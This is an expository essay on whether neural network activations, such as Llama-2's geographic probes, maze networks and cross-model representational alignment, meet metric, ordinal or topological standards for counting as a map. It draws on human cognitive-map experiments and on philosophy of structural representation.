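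Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the original network might store positions nonlinearly. But in their experiments, changing only the number of bins changed the quality of the map, which is a good reason to attribute much of the failure to the bins. Language models also receive their input as separate tokens, though a city's name appears in far more varied contexts than a bin does.

### Place names and static embeddings

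The probes that found latitude and longitude in Llama-2 passed the usual test, which uses randomly withheld places. Barenholtz found that their success largely disappears on two harder tests.

The comparison uses static embeddings, which are the fixed word embeddings described earlier. Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the embeddings of the words in its name, so no network processed the name. He then trained the same kind of linear probe on the places that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, using their split into training and test data. The first test measures how well the predictions order places within a country, using a correlation after subtracting each country's average. For the second test, he withheld a whole continent from training.

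| Representation | R² on random places | Correlation within countries | R² on withheld continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static) | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.06, 0.05 | −0.52, −0.89 |
| Word2Vec (static) | 0.54, 0.57 | 0.08, 0.06 | −0.40, −0.94 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.12 | −0.31, −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.35, 0.23 | −0.22, −0.64 |

In each cell, latitude comes first and longitude second. Word averages get more than halfway to Llama-2's score on random places, partly through associations that have little to do with position. Names of eastern places have embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

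Place names can also be ambiguous, so Barenholtz tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, each about one known place. They reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as Pythia. But their median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2, so representations with almost the same R² can differ greatly in precision.

Llama-2's remaining advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country. Predicting each country's average coordinates for every place in it gives a higher R² than the probes reach. When Barenholtz replaced Llama-2's predictions with their average for each country, its scores rose from 0.88 to 0.93 and 0.94, so the differences it predicted within countries had been lowering its scores.

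The activations contain more local detail than this suggests. Barenholtz removed from them everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. This removed only a fifth to a quarter of their variation, but the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe trained on what was left ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. When a probe is trained on the whole world, getting countries right reduces its error most, so training may give too little weight to weaker local signals. A poor within-country score from such a probe is therefore not good evidence that local order is missing.

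### What the withheld continents can rule out

If the activations preserved straight-line distances in latitude and longitude, a probe trained on four continents would place the fifth correctly. For every representation, the probe did worse than predicting the average, so none of them preserves those distances. The longitude results don't support the further conclusion that none contains a globe.

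Suppose activations form a perfect globe, and we train a longitude probe on places along the equator between 20 degrees west and 180 degrees east, roughly the range outside the Americas. Its R² on those places is 0.98. For a place at 90 degrees west, it predicts 67 degrees east, an error of 157 degrees. When the Americas were withheld from training, Llama-2's median longitude error there was 152.5 degrees, about what a perfect globe would produce. The static GloVe embeddings had an error of 142 degrees, so this test can't distinguish a good globe from a poor one.

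Latitude is more informative. On an evenly covered globe, the best linear formula for latitude in terms of x, y and z misses by less than 4 degrees between 65 degrees south and 65 degrees north. The Llama-2 probe's median latitude error was 34 degrees for Europe and 54 for Oceania when those continents were withheld from its training. An imperfect choice of coordinates can't easily account for errors that large. A probe trained to predict x, y and z would be a better test.

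The results for years differed slightly. With whole periods withheld, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11 for the year a historical figure died, while all the static embeddings scored below zero. The language models therefore extended the timeline a little beyond the periods used for training, but none of the representations ordered people well within a century.

Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, but does not claim that language models lack internal maps. Word associations can also produce a map-like geometry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives orderly spatial layouts from them alone, so a static embedding could have a geometry that resembles the world's. The static embeddings' good scores show that word associations can supply the information,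 but not whether static embeddings or language models arrange places like a map. The results on the withheld continents suggest that neither does. The largest language model tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger or newer ones might do better.

The Manhattan network is a useful comparison because, with random weights, it scored about 0.5 for both coordinates, close to the scores of static embeddings on the world's places. Even an untrained network preserves some regularities of its input, and nearby intersections probably occur in similar routes. Training raised both scores to 0.988, leaving very little of the variation in position unexplained. Average coordinates for each country could not account for this result, because all the intersections were in Manhattan.

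But Beckmann and colleagues withheld a random fifth of the intersections, most of which would have had neighbours in the training data. Their result is strong evidence that the network's activations vary smoothly with location across Manhattan. It doesn't show that a probe trained on the southern half of the island could locate intersections in the northern half.

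## Which standard trained networks have been found to meet

Some studies compare a network's activations with a known world layout, as Beckmann and colleagues did for Manhattan. Others compare the activations of two networks with each other, as Moschella and colleagues did, but agreement between two networks doesn't show that either one matches the world.

Disagreement between networks is more informative. If two networks both preserved the distances of the same world layout, their activation distances would be proportional to each other, so if they aren't, at least one network fails the metric standard. A similar limit applies to neighbour lists. If each network's lists contained 80% of the true neighbours, the two networks would share at least 60% of their neighbours. If they share only 20%, their average overlap with the true neighbours is at most 60%.

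### A maze network with coordinates in its input

Manir and Oates (2025), in *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation*, trained a small network to classify each cell of a 10 by 10 maze as on or off the shortest path between two opposite corners. After the first layer, distances between the cells' activations had a Pearson correlation of 0.904 and a Spearman correlation of 0.909 with distances in the maze. Manir and Oates treat a high Spearman correlation as a sign that the network preserves the maze's topology, and a high Pearson correlation as a sign that it also preserves relative distances.

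Neither correlation is high enough to show that the network meets the metric or ordinal standard. If the two lists of distances have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.909 means that about one in eight pairs of distances is in the wrong order. The Pearson correlation is easier to judge when compared with those of hypothetical layouts of the same 100 cells.

| Layout of the cells | Pearson correlation with straight-line distances |
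|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | about 0 |
| Every cell at the centre of its quarter of the maze | 0.68 |
| Correct columns, with all rows merged into one | 0.68 |
| Correct grid stretched to twice its width | 0.89 |
| First layer of the trained network | 0.90 |
| Correct grid | 1 |

A score of 0.90 could come from a stretched grid, a curved one or an accurate one with a lot of noise. A Shepard diagram would help distinguish them. The stretched grid would give a wedge between two straight lines, one twice as steep as the other, while noise would give a band of fairly even thickness. Manir and Oates do not include one. They also describe the maze distances as straight-line in one place and as Manhattan distances (steps along the grid) in another. The two correlate at 0.97 on this grid, so the choice could change the score by a few hundredths.

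A more serious problem is that each cell's row and column numbers were among the network's inputs. Multiplying two coordinates by a large set of random weights roughly preserves the distances between cells, so an untrained network might have scored about as well. Manir and Oates don't report a score for one, but they did test the network with random noise in place of the input features, keeping the connections between cells. The correlation on three mazes was between −0.02 and −0.06, compared with an average of about 0.86 with the real features. The layout therefore seems to have come from the coordinates in the input, not from the maze's connections or the path-finding task.

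In another of their experiments, a network trained on 8-by-8 mazes reached correlations of 0.95 to 0.96 on mazes of up to 14 by 14 cells. But its training explicitly rewarded preserving grid distances, so this is weak evidence that such a layout emerges without that reward.

### A grid that is regular locally and curved globally

In *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate unknown points on a 20-by-20 grid. Each puzzle gave the positions of some points and relationships between points, such as one being halfway between two others or four forming a square. The network was given no coordinates and instead represented each of the 400 grid positions by an embedding of 128 numbers, initially random. Training arranged these embeddings into a grid, and the trained network located 99.5% of the unknown points correctly on new puzzles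 of similar difficulty.

When Mojžíšek and colleagues plotted patches of 4 by 4 positions using each patch's two strongest principal components, the patches looked like regular grids. Plotted in three components, the whole grid lay on a cup-shaped surface, and about five components accounted for most of the variation. Only points on a plane can preserve the distances of a flat grid, so the network fails the metric standard over the whole grid, although it may come close within small patches.

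A second plot, made with UMAP, shows the same embeddings as a nearly flat grid. UMAP works mainly from each point's nearest neighbours, so the plot is evidence that neighbouring positions stayed together, but not that distances were preserved.

The way the network selects its answers helps to explain the curve. It scores each grid position by the inner product of that position's embedding with the activation for the unknown point, and selects the position with the highest score. On a flat, evenly spaced grid, the embedding for any position other than a corner is the average of the embeddings on either side of it. Its score is then the average of their scores, so it can't be higher than both, and only a corner could have the single highest score. The network therefore couldn't solve the puzzles while preserving the metric exactly. A slight outward curve allows positions other than corners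 to have the highest score.

This fits a result from Mojžíšek and colleagues, who started training from a perfectly flat grid. The network reached 90% accuracy within 10 passes through the data instead of almost 50. But the grid became steadily more curved, and ended up about as curved as the one that had started from random numbers.

Path lengths along the surface could still match distances on the grid. A sheet of paper can be rolled into a cylinder without stretching, but not into a cup, so a cup in three dimensions would distort path lengths. In four dimensions, a sheet can curve in both directions without stretching, and its three-dimensional projection can look like a cup. The plots therefore don't show whether path lengths match grid distances, and Mojžíšek and colleagues don't compare the two.

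### Comparing networks with each other

Most of the large studies have no real-world layout to compare a network's geometry with. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Its evidence came from giving vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and giving language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its ten nearest neighbours for each caption tended to match a vision model's ten nearest neighbours for the corresponding image.

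Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, which is how many numbers each activation contains. Centred kernel alignment compares two tables of inner products between items' activations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated activations are nearly at right angles, so each table has large values where an item is paired with itself and small values elsewhere, which makes any two such tables look alike. If the activations of n items each consist of d independent random numbers, the expected score is about d/(n + d), or 0.80 for 1,024 items and 4,096 numbers. Width affects neighbour overlap much less. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, its chance level is about 0.01 at any width.

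The other cause is that researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best score, because they rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects make them look more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by permutation calibration. They shuffle which caption goes with which image, applying the same shuffle at every layer, and again take the best score over all pairs of layers. After several hundred shuffles, they find the threshold t that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

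(observed score − t) ÷ (1 − t),

or zero if the observed score is below t. An alignment of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a neighbour overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 only falls to 0.13.

They applied this to 204 model pairs, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

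| Similarity score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Centred kernel alignment (unbiased version) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removes much of the trend in the global scores but almost none of the trend in neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and they call this claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The networks still have some global similarity, because all 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on global measures. The remaining trend in the global scores, a correlation of 0.45, is moderate.

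They also report that networks agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They tested this with a version of centred kernel alignment that gives weight only to very short distances, and its scores were no better than chance for most pairs of networks. The test may have been too narrow to detect agreement about distances even if there was some. It converts a distance d into a similarity of e^(−50d²), which is effectively zero when d is around 1, as it often is between activations of length 1. The uncalibrated scores were close to 1, as expected if each item resembled only itself.

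### Separating scale from distance

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while centred kernel alignment is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either difference could explain the contrast between their results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these differences with a two-by-two design, using the same kind of data and again 204 pairs of models.

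| Scale | Which items are linked | Whether the links also have similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | The same overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | The same overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree joins all the items into one structure with the smallest possible total length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect it. A tree over n items has n − 1 links. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of these links that two networks have in common. For 1,024 items, its chance level is about 0.002.

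After calibration, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than chance at both scales. Both kinds of overlap generally increased with model size. The researchers conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a global structure of relations.

The tree connects everything but depends little on the overall layout. On the eight-station railway line, it consists of the seven links between adjacent stations. Layout C bends the line, but its adjacent stations are still closer together than its two ends, so it has the same tree and a spanning-tree overlap of 1. Now suppose there are 100 islands far apart, with 400 places on each. Only 99 of the tree's 39,999 links run between islands, so a network could scramble the islands' positions and still have an overlap of at least 0.997.

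To add agreement in distance, the researchers divide each network's distances by their 90th percentile, which puts them on a common scale. They then give each shared link the weight

e^(−|log(distance in one network ÷ distance in the other)| ÷ τ),

where τ sets how strict the test is. A lower τ requires a closer match. The table gives the weight of a single link for three sizes of mismatch, then the average scores of the real models as a share of their scores without weights.

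| τ | Link 1% off | Link 10% off | Link 50% off | Models, local | Models, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.055 |

At τ = 0.01, agreement falls to less than 6% of its baseline at both scales. But much of this fall comes from the measure itself, since lowering τ reduces the weight of every link that isn't a perfect match. Even two networks that agreed to within 1% on every distance could lose almost two-thirds of their score.

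The models' distances may not differ much. If mismatches averaged about 17%, with small mismatches more common than large ones, the local scores would be roughly 0.87, 0.39 and 0.06, almost the same as the real scores. This comparison is rough because the real scores are calibrated and use the best pair of layers at each setting. Whether 17% is good agreement also depends on how much the distances vary, because if nearly all neighbours are at similar distances, unrelated links would match about as well.

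The change in the trend with model size is more informative. Within each family, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between model size and alignment. Multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change this correlation, so a built-in proportional fall in scores can't explain a weaker trend.

| Models ranked by size | Scale | No weights | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
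|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | Global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision | Local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

All four declines from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 are statistically significant. Larger models are more alike in which items they group together, but this tendency weakens when their distances also have to match. The results at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, are weaker evidence. If a fifth of the 1,023 tree links were shared, their weights at that setting would add up to only about half a link. Scores that small are easily dominated by noise, which alone would weaken a rank correlation. The drop for language models between τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 is more convincing, because many links still contribute to the score. For vision models, the trend changes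 little over that range.

The researchers found a similar fall when they replaced straight-line distances with distances adapted to the local shape of the data, and when they compared video models with language models.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Both studies find that neighbour overlap increases with model size and that agreement about distances is weaker. They disagree about global structure. Gröger and colleagues see convergence as local, while *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* attributes the contrast to the difference between relations and distances, and finds shared relations at both local and global scales.

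*From Plato to Aristotle* weakens both positions. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the tree links that the vision and language models shared. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly measures local agreement, which helps explain its rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs. The models also shared more of the other tree links than chance predicts, but the number of these shared links did not clearly increase with model size.

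The calibration itself may also partly explain the loss of the global trend. Suppose two networks match best at a pair of layers with an alignment of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.30. Calibrating that pair alone would give 0.43. But if another pair of layers has a chance level of 0.55, the best shuffled score comes from that pair, and the calibrated score falls to 0.11. For the first generation of LLaMA models, calibrating the best score changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the comparison used a fixed middle or final layer, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out global convergence.

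Even the result for neighbours depends on dataset size. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the trend with language performance weakened when the comparison set grew beyond 1,024 items. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a set that size but only the closest 0.001% of a million items, so the larger set tests much finer distinctions. In some of the tests in *From Plato to Aristotle*, overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset. Networks may therefore share broad groups of similar items but differ in the closest matches within them.

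### Controls for each standard

Shuffling the labels gives the chance level for any of these scores, provided that layers are chosen in the same way for the shuffled data as for the real data. This comparison matters most for scores such as centred kernel alignment. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the rank correlation between two tables of distances stayed near zero for unrelated data at every width, so width alone is unlikely to produce false evidence of ordinal preservation.

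Shuffling all the items gives a baseline that is easy to beat, however, because two networks can exceed it by agreeing only on broad groups. Suppose 1,024 items fall into 32 equal topics, and two networks agree on the topics but on nothing within them. Their overlap for ten neighbours is 10/31, or 0.32, which is more than 30 times the chance level of 0.01. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data require shuffles that preserve the groups. Shuffling only within topics would raise the baseline to 0.32, and a higher score would show agreement on finer detail. For a world map, a researcher could shuffle cities within each country, for the same reason that Barenholtz used country averages to assess coordinate probes. Rankings of distances need this baseline too, since placing each maze cell at the centre of its quarter already gives a Pearson correlation of 0.68.

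An untrained network shows how much of the layout was already in the input. Shuffling can't show this, because it also destroys any layout that came from the input. The maze network could easily beat shuffled labels just by passing on the coordinates it was given. Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated random networks given the same inputs had a calibrated alignment of zero, but those inputs were random numbers, not maze positions. The Manhattan network did clearly outscore its untrained version.

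Claims about distances need a further control, such as keeping the shared links and shuffling only their lengths in one of the networks. Shuffling the items removes most of the shared links, so it doesn't test whether the lengths of those links match better than chance. If shuffling only the lengths barely changed the weighted score, the apparent agreement would come from link lengths being similar in general, not from the same links being longer in both networks.

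## Which standard justifies calling a representation a map

Psychologists and biologists were arguing over the word "map" long before anyone probed a language model for latitude and longitude. They asked whether people and animals navigate with a cognitive map, an internal representation of their surroundings. *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?* (Bennett, 1996) identified two main definitions of the term: a memory of landmarks powerful enough to allow new shortcuts, and, from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, any representation of space. Bennett argued that no animal had conclusively met the stricter first definition, because simpler explanations of the shortcuts were always possible.

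In *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals*, Gallistel and Cramer (1996) describe a cognitive map as a representation that an animal uses to navigate. It represents at least some of the geometric relationships among the animal's home, its goals and the surrounding terrain. It may include distances and directions, but it doesn't have to.

Research on human navigation often compares three ways people might represent space. In a Euclidean map, every place has a position in one flat coordinate system. A topological graph records only which places are linked by a path. A labelled graph adds the approximate length of each path and the angles at junctions, but these labels need not fit a single layout. The Euclidean map corresponds to metric preservation, and the topological graph resembles the neighbour-list standard, although the paths between linked places can be long.

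Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, found that people learn more than which places connect. Their participants explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then tried to walk from one object to another by the shortest route. On successful trials, 63% of the direct routes and 90% of the detours were ones they had never walked. They also typically chose the route that was shortest in metres over longer routes with the same number of junctions, which a purely topological graph can't explain.

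### A maze with wormholes

To distinguish a Euclidean map from a labelled graph, *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) used a maze that no flat map can show accurately. People walked around a real room 12 metres square while a headset showed them a hedge maze with a home position and eight objects. One version of the maze had two invisible wormholes. When someone walked through one, the computer moved them 6 or 10 metres across the maze and rotated the maze by 90 degrees. The views at the two ends matched, so the change was seamless.

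The wormholes gave some objects two locations in the real room. A person who walked directly from home always reached the cactus at the same spot, but a person who came from the bookcase through a wormhole reached it 6 metres away. Training used only direct paths from home, which avoided the wormholes, so everyone had enough information to place the objects correctly on a flat map.

Twenty people learned the wormhole maze and 19 learned an ordinary version. Both groups learned about equally fast, needing 1.77 and 1.61 attempts per object. About half of each group then walked between objects through the corridors. On trials where a wormhole offered a shorter route, the wormhole group took it 84% of the time, and their average path was 6.4 metres, compared with 12.3 metres in the ordinary maze.

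The others took shortcuts. When they reached the starting object, the maze vanished, and they walked straight towards the place where they remembered the target. In the ordinary maze, their average direction was only 4 degrees off. In the wormhole maze, it was 37 degrees off, towards the target's location as reached through the wormhole, which was 45 degrees from the true direction. (Individual attempts were imprecise in both groups, varying by about 30 degrees.)

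If every object has one position, the direction from the cactus to the bookcase must be the opposite of the direction from the bookcase to the cactus. On average, people's shortcuts between such pairs were within 9 degrees of opposite in the ordinary maze, but 75 degrees off in the wormhole maze.

A second experiment, with 11 people, added targets on either side of an object near a wormhole. In 66% of cases, people's shortcuts put that object on the wrong side of its neighbour. Only one of the 11 reported noticing anything odd about the maze, and nobody in the first experiment did.

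Warren and colleagues conclude that people have a labelled graph, which would let them estimate a shortcut by adding up the distances and turns along a remembered route. If the route passes through a wormhole, the total points towards the wormhole location. The data favoured this account over a Euclidean map by more than 100 to 1, but that comparison used an accurate map, which predicts no bias.

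### Could a distorted flat map explain the shortcuts?

Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, reanalysed the same data with a distorted map as the rival. They started with a graph of the maze, labelled with the distances and turns a walker would experience, including those through the wormholes. They then placed every corner on a flat plane and adjusted the positions to match the labels as closely as possible, though a perfect match was impossible. On the resulting map, a shortcut is the straight line between two objects.

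They measured each shortcut relative to the corridor where it started, not the room. This affects the two-way comparison between the cactus and the bookcase. If the corridor at the bookcase is rotated on the map but the corridor at the cactus is not, the two shortcuts will be exactly opposite on the map but not in the room. The 75-degree discrepancy therefore rules out only accurate flat maps.

The two models predicted the shortcuts about equally well. In the first experiment, the average error was 12.4 degrees for the labelled graph and 15.3 degrees for the distorted map. In the second, the errors were 5.7 and 2.4 degrees, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with only 10 or 11 people a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Baumann and Mallot also found two possible maps and reported the one that fit people's shortcuts better, even though it matched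 the labels less well.

Baumann and Mallot also compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises a model for each adjustable number. In the first experiment the map scored 222 and the graph 406, which strongly favours the map because lower is better. Almost all of this gap of 184 comes from the penalty. The graph has 162 adjustable numbers and the map has 82, and for 10 people the penalty on the extra 80 is 80 × ln 10, or about 184. The penalty is meant to offset a model's freedom to fit the data, but Baumann and Mallot took the graph's labels from the maze and calculated the map's positions from those labels. Apart from choosing between two maps, they fitted neither set of numbers to people's shortcuts. The map's better score is therefore weak evidence that people have a flat map.

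The distorted map also has corridors that cross, whereas none of the participants' sketch maps had crossed paths. Baumann and Mallot suggest that people might think of such crossings as paths on different levels. The experiments are good evidence against an accurate Euclidean map and against a purely topological graph, but they don't settle whether people have a labelled graph or a distorted map.

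### Two rooms that overlap

McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, found evidence for a flat map in a different impossible space. Their 64 participants explored two virtual rooms, each containing four objects. For half of the participants, the rooms were each 4.1 metres wide but shared a space 7.2 metres wide, so they overlapped by a metre, though nobody reported noticing the overlap.

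When these participants later arranged the eight objects on a screen, their maps resembled ordinary side-by-side rooms, which they had never seen, more than the overlapping rooms they had walked through. The average R² was 0.86 for the ordinary layout and 0.75 for the overlapping one. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the differences on two related measures were significant. The shapes of the rooms are more convincing evidence. In the overlapping rooms, the objects formed a rectangle 1.31 times as wide as it was long. People had squeezed each room to make both fit, so the ratio in their maps was 0.95, the same as in the ordinary rooms.

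The task may have encouraged this, because the screen showed a single floor on which to place everything. A separate pointing task gave a more mixed result. For some questions, the two layouts gave nearly opposite correct directions. A person who relied entirely on the side-by-side layout should have been wrong by close to 180 degrees, but the average error was 82 degrees.

McAvan and McNamara conclude that people keep coherent flat maps of small areas within a larger map that is inconsistent. Baumann and Mallot allow for a similar mixture, in which someone has an accurate map of a city square but remembers the way to other squares only as a series of turns. They also cite recordings of grid cells, whose firing patterns at first follow the walls of separate compartments and later extend across them. A representation can therefore meet different standards at different scales and stages of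 learning.

### Maps and lists of facts

Philosophers have approached the question by comparing maps with sentences. Camp argues in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that a map uses spatial structure to represent spatial structure. Placing a symbol on a map can only mean that something is at a location, whereas a sentence can attribute almost any property to almost anything. Rescorla makes the related point in *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* that some robots navigate by calculating with maps whose structure is geometric, not logical.

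A neural network could answer questions about distance from a memorised list, so good answers are not enough to show that it has a map. A list of all the distances between 1,000 towns has 499,500 entries, and someone could change any one of them without affecting the rest. A flat map of the same towns needs only 2,000 coordinates, and moving one town changes its distance from almost every other town.

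Taken literally, Camp's description would exclude all neural networks, since the distance between two activations is not a physical distance. It would also exclude maps of dates. In *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps*, Robins, Aronowitz and Stolk describe how researchers have extended the idea of a cognitive map to non-spatial information, often without explaining what remains map-like about it. One approach they discuss requires the information to be structured like space. All the standards compared here are more precise versions of that requirement.

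### Distances and shortcuts

The argument for the metric standard is that a map lets its user find routes between two places that they haven't travelled before, including the straight line. Following that line requires a direction and a distance. A representation can provide these consistently for every pair of places only if it gives each place a position in a single coordinate system, with distances in proportion. On this view, a representation that preserves only rankings or neighbours is not a map.

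The position doesn't require a known scale or location. Camp gives the example of a plan for a country estate whose owner hasn't decided how large to make it or where to build it. The plan still shows where the pond goes relative to the garden. Metric preservation also leaves scale and location open.

A labelled graph is harder for the metric standard to exclude, because its user can find approximate shortcuts by adding up distances and turns, without a coordinate system. Defenders of the standard can reply that these shortcuts may depend on the route. Suppose a ring road links 36 towns, with 1 kilometre of straight road between neighbours and a turn of 10 degrees at each town. A graph records the lengths correctly but gives every turn as 9.5 degrees. For towns five steps apart, the calculated distance is only 15 metres too long. But following the labels all the way round leads to a point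 1.9 kilometres from the start, and the calculated direction to the opposite town differs by 9 degrees between the clockwise and anticlockwise routes.

A flat map can't contain this contradiction, because the ring has to close. If the map spreads the missing 18 degrees evenly over the 36 towns, every turn becomes the correct 10 degrees. Baumann and Mallot see this as the main advantage of a flat map, because a better measurement of one path improves the estimates of others. That is a good reason to have a map, but it doesn't show that a system needs one to take shortcuts.

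World maps are another problem for the metric position. No flat map of the whole Earth keeps all distances in proportion, yet world maps are still considered maps. The usual answer is that a reader who knows the projection can calculate the true distances. But this weakens the requirement from keeping distances in proportion to making them recoverable by a known rule. Layout B, where distances level off, would then qualify too, because its formula can be reversed.

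### Connections and railway diagrams

The standard argument for a weaker requirement uses the London Underground diagram. People call it a map and use it successfully, but it shows which stations are linked and in what order, not how far apart they are. If the diagram is a map, accurate distances can't be necessary. Camp describes a similar formal account of maps by Casati and Varzi, in which one region of a map is part of another, or touches it, exactly when the corresponding regions of the world are related in the same way. Their account leaves out distance, direction and orientation.

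Critics can object that this makes maps too common. A family tree also preserves connections, but few people would call it a map. Camp would reply that its branches represent descent, not spatial relations. By the same reasoning, the links in a neural network's representation must correspond to something spatial (or, in the extended sense, to something like time), and a researcher must say what that is.

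The objection is stronger against neighbour lists. As the earlier example of 100 countries in random positions showed, a network can keep most places' nearest neighbours without any information about which countries border each other. But the Underground diagram also shows how the whole system connects, so a passenger can plan a journey from one end of London to the other. A defender of the topological position should therefore require correct connections between regions as well as a high average overlap of neighbours.

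Even then, the diagram supports only some uses of a map. A visitor who uses it to decide whether to walk between two stations can easily misjudge the distance. The example shows that a map can lack accurate distances, but it does not show that a claim about connections supports the same conclusions as a claim about distances.

### Comparisons and rankings

A defender of the ordinal standard can argue that many practical questions are comparisons. Someone who needs a hospital wants to know which one is nearest, and a complete ranking of distances answers every such question. If there are enough places and the layout has as many dimensions as the world, the ranking also nearly determines the distances. The ordinal standard then provides almost everything the metric standard does, while allowing the kind of compression that training on text may produce.

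Activations usually have far more dimensions than the world, so they can preserve the ranking of distances while badly distorting their proportions. A ranking of single distances can't settle comparisons that involve a sum, such as which of two journeys is longer. Suppose A is 3 kilometres from B, B is 4 kilometres from C, and A is 6 kilometres from D. Travelling from A to C through B is longer than travelling from A to D. If D were 8 kilometres from A, the three distances would have the same ranking, but the journey through B would be shorter.

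Whether a ranking of distances is enough depends on what the network does with it. A researcher may be able to recover the true layout by looking for a two-dimensional arrangement with the same ranking, but then the researcher is making the map. The network would have that map only if its later layers did something equivalent, such as converting the compressed distances back into proportionate ones. If the network only compares single distances, the conversion is unnecessary and the network uses only the ranking.

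### The triviality objection

Philosophers discuss this dependence on use under the name "structural representation". In Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations*, a structural correspondence requires a pairing of internal states with things in the world, and a relation among the internal states that holds exactly when a matching relation holds among the things. For example, two activations might be 0.5 apart exactly when their stations are 1 kilometre apart. Metric, ordinal and topological preservation are all structural correspondences, but they preserve different relations.

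The triviality objection is that a researcher can nearly always find some correspondence. Suppose the activations for the eight railway stations are eight random points. A researcher can list the seven pairs of activations whose stations are adjacent and define only those pairs as "linked". The links then match the railway perfectly, although the activations contain no information about it. If the researcher may also choose which activation stands for which station, even a natural relation such as numerical order can be made to match. As long as the eight points have different first numbers, the researcher can sort them by that number and assign them in order to stations 1 to 8.

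Researchers can address this problem by fixing their choices in advance. In most of the studies described earlier, the input determines the pairing, so the activation for the word "Paris" is paired with the city. Straight-line distance was also not invented to fit a particular map. But researchers still make other choices, such as the layer, projection or scale, and these can improve a match, as the logarithmic scale for GPT-2's years shows. A permutation baseline that repeats the same choices shows how much they contribute.

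A correspondence can pass this test even if the system doesn't use it. Artiga gives the example of the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One explanation is that strongly connected neurons use less energy when they are close together. If that is the only reason, moving the neurons while keeping their connections would leave vision unchanged, and the brain would not be using the layout as a map. Similarly, the maze network that received each maze cell's row and column as input may not use its layout as a map.

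### The inferences a system draws

On the use-relative position, an internal structure is a map for a system only if the system relies on the match between internal and external relations. Different inferences rely on different relations. Planning a train journey requires knowing which stations are connected, choosing the nearest hospital requires knowing how hospitals rank by distance, and walking straight to an unseen place requires knowing its distance and direction. The standard a system's map must meet therefore depends on which inferences the system actually draws.

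Artiga shows that a loose definition of "use" includes very simple mechanisms. A cricket has a cell that fires rapidly when it detects a bat's ultrasound and slowly otherwise. The cricket uses both firing rates, and the relation between them matches a relation between the sounds. But the cricket doesn't use that relation, because doubling the ratio between the rates would make no difference as long as each rate still went with the right sound.

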